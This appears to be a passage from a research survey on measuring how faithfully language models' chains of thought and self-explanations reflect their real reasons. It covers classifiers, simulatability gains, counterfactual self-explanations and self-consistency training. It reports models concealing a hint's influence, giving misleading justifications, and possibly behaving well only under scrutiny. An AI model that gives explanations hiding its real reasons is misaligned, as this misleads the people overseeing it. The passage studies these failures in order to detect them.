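Researchers who agree that omission is a fault still have to decide what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced answers from the 12 open-weight models. Searching for set phrases gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the chains where the search found nothing raised the rate to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer gave 69.7%.

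The phrase search's 74.4% is doubtful, because the paper's rates for each type of hint imply about 82%. The gap between the other two classifiers doesn't have this problem. It was largest for the professor hint, where the combined system gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%.

In a typical disagreement, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then does its own analysis and "also" arrives at B. The phrase search labels this faithful because the chain mentions the professor, while Claude labels it unfaithful because the chain presents the analysis as the reason for its answer. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them.

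Claude's verdict seems better here. The model had chosen a different option before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A chain like this may mislead readers more than one that never mentions the hint, because readers learn about the hint and then read that it didn't matter.

The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the combined system and seventh with Claude as the classifier, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A difference between two published rates may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models.

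## Judging an explanation by how well it predicts the model

Young's classifiers disagreed about whether a chain of thought had acknowledged a hint. Researchers can avoid this disagreement by giving the explanation to an observer and checking whether it helps them predict what the model will do. How well an observer can predict the model's behavior is called simulatability. Measuring it doesn't require looking inside the model.

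In forward simulation, an early version of this test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's decision on that same input. An explanation can pass by revealing the decision, as in "I approved the refund because the kettle is nearly new." Recent studies of self-explanations instead ask for the model's decision on a related input. For example, a model might approve a refund for a kettle bought 10 days ago and explain that the purchase is within the 30-day limit. The observer predicts its decision on a kettle bought 40 days ago, and the experimenter then runs the model on that case to check the prediction.

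In the version set out in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the observer $O$ predicts twice. Both times they see the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the related input $x'$, but only the second time do they see the explanation $e$:

$$\hat y'_{\text{without}} = O(x, y, x') \qquad\qquad \hat y'_{\text{with}} = O(x, y, e, x')$$

If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions over many related inputs, the explanation's score is the gain:

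$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} \qquad\qquad \text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the observer predicts 70 of 100 refund decisions correctly without explanations and 82 with them. The gain is 12 points, and the normalized gain is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40, so the observer made 40% fewer errors with explanations. If the observer had predicted 80 correctly without them, the same 82 would give a normalized gain of only 0.10. Measuring accuracy only with explanations would credit them for decisions the observer could already predict.

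### The 2026 test of self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, introduced the normalized gain and applied it to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions with two possible answers from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, and whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. For six of the datasets, the related inputs were other records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The study used 7,000 pairs of inputs and five language models as observers, four of which were also among the 18.

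Explanations helped the observers predict the behavior of all 18 models. The table shows six of these models. An explanation counts as "highly misleading" if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
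| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest normalized gain, 36.5%. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models, nor did having Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 reason for longer. For the Qwen models, the short explanations given to users helped more than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

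In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so the stated principle can't be the whole reason. Dilemmas like this had the lowest average normalized gain of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have done better without its explanations.

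A perfect score wasn't possible, because a model sometimes gave different answers to the same question. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8%, about twice the measured figure. Randomness therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The "highly misleading" label overstates the harm somewhat, since it can apply to an explanation even if the observers would have been wrong without it.

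Another reason to doubt what the gains mean is that an explanation could improve predictions just by making the model's answer sound settled, without naming the right cause. When the answer hadn't changed, observers without an explanation still predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the observer, compared with 12% to 20% for observers with one.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the replacements kept about nine tenths of the gain. The other model has no access to the process behind the answer, so its explanation can only be a sensible guess. That guess may well be right, since models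 trained on similar text probably rely on similar things, but most of the gain doesn't depend on the model reporting anything about itself.

The gains may also be limited to questions like these. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in real conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Its explanations usually gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

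Observers then had to predict which edits would change behaviour of this kind in two Qwen models. The models' own explanations didn't help any of the five observers, including Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to give better explanations helped the weak observers but hurt the strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this result differs from the February one because the tasks were different. People seldom need help to predict that a model will take a patient's chest pain into account, but they need it more when a model does something strange.

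### Can a model say what would change its answer?

A model can also predict its own output. If it rated a 60-year-old man at high risk of heart disease, its explanation might be that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. This is a counterfactual self-explanation, and anyone who can run the model can test it by entering the same case with a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation.

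Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had only two to four features, so the researchers could get a model's answer for every possible combination and find the smallest change that would reverse it. When asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed, 46% of the time, the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That reveals almost nothing about how small a change would be enough to reverse o3's answer.

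When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made one that was too small. On the income questions, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest effective change only 14.9% of the time.

o3 always correctly identified the smallest of several changes, so bad arithmetic didn't cause its failures. Random variation wasn't the main cause either. When the researchers reworded the income questions in 50 ways, 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes still failed under every wording. The failures may simply occur because models don't try to predict their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 70B never did so in the 30 reasoning chains that the researchers read, and it often wrote as if some other model would make the decision. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

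*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also found that models' answers often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They had ten Llama and Qwen models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the same model would label them differently. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success, whereas Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between success and general ability.

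Differences between the tasks probably explain this disagreement too. Replacing "terrible" with "great" would change almost any reader's opinion of a review, so a model can succeed by understanding English. But it can't use general knowledge to work out the number of square feet at which its own prediction switches. Kalyvas and colleagues also had models identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible, but they were less accurate because the edits changed the models' answers less often.

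Karvonen and colleagues asked models an easier question, whether their answer would change if the hint were removed. Without special training, Qwen3-8B almost always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always said no, whether or not the hint had mattered. They then trained the models on the measured effects of thousands of other edits, none involving hints. When the hint was a user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, the trained Qwen3-8B recognized 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and wrongly said it had mattered in 9% of the others.

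A different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour on ordinary prompts equally well. Both models had apparently learned to predict this behaviour from examples rather than through introspection.

### Is this only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that behavioural tests don't measure faithfulness. These tests change an input or a chain of thought and compare what the model writes before and after. They don't examine what happens inside the model, so they only show whether its outputs are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency and consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For instance, a model might use different parameters to produce its answers and its explanations and still keep the two in agreement.

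They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results varied widely. On one task, Llama 2 7B's explanations counted as faithful in 1% to 65% of cases, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored about 100% on some tests and 0% on others because its answers stayed the same when the experimenters changed its reasoning. An unchanged answer passes a test that paraphrases the reasoning but fails one that deletes it.

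Their own measure estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then scores the similarity of the two patterns from −1 to 1. This is closer to the model's workings, but they accept that it still measures self-consistency.

Passing a prediction test isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful. The use of separate parameters for the answer and the explanation is a poor reason for this conclusion, though, because an explanation can be true whichever parameters produced it. A faithful explanation can also fail the test. If a model reasons differently about two similar patients, an accurate explanation of one answer may lead to a wrong prediction about the other.

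The term "self-consistency" also understates what these tests show. They compare an explanation with the model's behavior, not with another statement that may also be false. If changing only the purchase date in a refund request reliably switches the model from approving to refusing, then the date affects its decisions, and an explanation that cites the date agrees with that fact. The experiment doesn't show how the model gets from the date to the decision, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is much stronger against explanations that describe inner steps.

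Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an opinion paper from August, propose training models to be self-consistent. They define a function $\phi$ that is 0 when a model's outputs on related inputs fit together and −1 when they don't, and add its average to the ordinary training objective:

$$\text{ordinary objective} + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{average}(\phi)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. To test a chain of thought, the trainer changes whatever it presents as decisive, and $\phi$ is 0 if the model's new answer fits what the chain implied and −1 if it doesn't. If 3 of 10 such tests fail, $\phi$ averages −0.3. Cheah and colleagues apply the same idea by rewarding a model for mentioning a word only when the word mattered.

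A model can improve this score by changing its explanations or its decisions. Suppose it follows the manager's wishes but cites the 30-day limit. It could learn to cite the manager or to apply the limit. The shop's owner would probably prefer that it apply the limit, which would make its future explanations true but leave its explanations of past refunds false. The model could also score well by refusing every refund and saying that it always refuses. Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective to guard against solutions like this. They also warn that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, since a model could learn a coherent way of behaving well only when it expects scrutiny.

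### Predicting well for the wrong reason

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a model's decisions with heat maps over the words of the input. The program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users trust the maps that look sensible and distrust the others, so the program helps them make better decisions, even though every map misrepresents what the model relied on.

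These users are judging whether an answer is correct, not predicting the model, so the example doesn't directly refute the prediction test, but it does refute forward simulation. In a task with two possible answers, an observer who knows the right one and has noticed the pattern can predict every decision from maps that are false by design. Content words mean that the model gave the right answer, and punctuation means that it gave the other. The trick mostly stops working with related inputs, because the observer already sees the original answer and randomly chosen words don't show what the model will do when the input changes.

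Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a real case of such a trick. Experimenters sometimes replace the names of the possible answers with labels such as "Class_0" to stop observers from solving the task themselves. Poché and colleagues added a useless explanation that only gave the hidden name, for example by listing "surgeon" as the concept behind Class_0, and it beat all the other concept-based explanations they tested. When the names were visible, observers with no explanation or examples could agree with a classifier over 70% of the time on some datasets. The researchers had chosen the test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means the observers were making many of the same mistakes.

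The prediction test has more trouble with explanations that cite a correlate of the cause instead of the cause itself. Suppose the model always follows the manager, who nearly always favours refunds within 30 days and opposes later ones. The explanation "I apply the 30-day limit" then correctly predicts the model's decision on 95 of 100 ordinary requests. If the observer would have predicted 70 correctly without it, the normalized gain is 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83, more than twice the best result in the February study. But the explanation is false, and it leads to the wrong prediction whenever the manager disagrees with the limit.

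Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-8B. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. If people tend to list popular shows first, the explanation "it picks popular shows" will predict the model's choices well except on lists ordered differently.

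The February study is partly protected against this problem, because its related inputs differ in only one or two features. But those inputs were taken from real data to keep them realistic, so the study couldn't test combinations that never occur there. If every manager in the records agreed with the 30-day limit, no pair of records could show whether the model followed the manager or the limit.

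### What users need from an explanation

A defender of the prediction test can reply that the experimenter chose the wrong inputs. The false explanation fails if the test includes requests where following the manager and following the limit would lead to different decisions. If an explanation predicts the model on every input that could matter to the shop, it is hard to see what else the owner needs. The owner wants to know what the model will decide for the next customer, and that decision will be the same under any two inner processes that always lead to the same decisions.

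This is a good reply for anyone who has to rely on a model, and it fits the sorting programs that Lyu and colleagues used as an example. Someone who only wants a sorted list doesn't care which program produced it. But the test now depends heavily on the choice of inputs. An experimenter must already suspect the manager to think of testing requests where the manager and the limit disagree, so "well chosen" means chosen to separate the stated cause from other possible causes. Experimenters therefore still need good guesses about what the process might be, even though they no longer need access to it.

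Some people also need an explanation of a decision the model has already made. If a model rated a defendant as dangerous because of his postcode, "he has earlier convictions" is the wrong explanation to give the judge, even if it would predict the model's ratings of most other defendants. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure both whether explanations are faithful and whether they help people act.

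### The model's other answers as the source

The prediction test brings back part of the older definition of faithfulness. The experimenter compares an explanation with a list of the model's decisions on related inputs, much as an annotator compares a summary with an article, so the "according to" test can be used again. If the model in the list approves every request up to 30 days and refuses every later one, whatever the manager wants, then according to the list, the model applies a 30-day limit. Anyone can check this without knowing how a neural network works.

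The model didn't write its explanation from the list of decisions, so the list isn't a source in the usual sense. Most of the decisions don't exist until the experimenter asks for them. Unlike an article, the list of possible requests is also endless, and the experimenter sees only the decisions they thought to test. An explanation that fits 100 decisions may fail on the next one. For example, "I apply the 30-day limit" might fit the first 100 only because the manager had no reason to dispute any of those customers' refunds.

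Omissions also count differently. A summary of the policy can be faithful without mentioning the manager, because the policy doesn't mention the manager either. An explanation that leaves out the manager loses points whenever the manager's wishes change a decision that the observer has to predict, but it can leave out the customer's name without penalty if the name never changes a decision.
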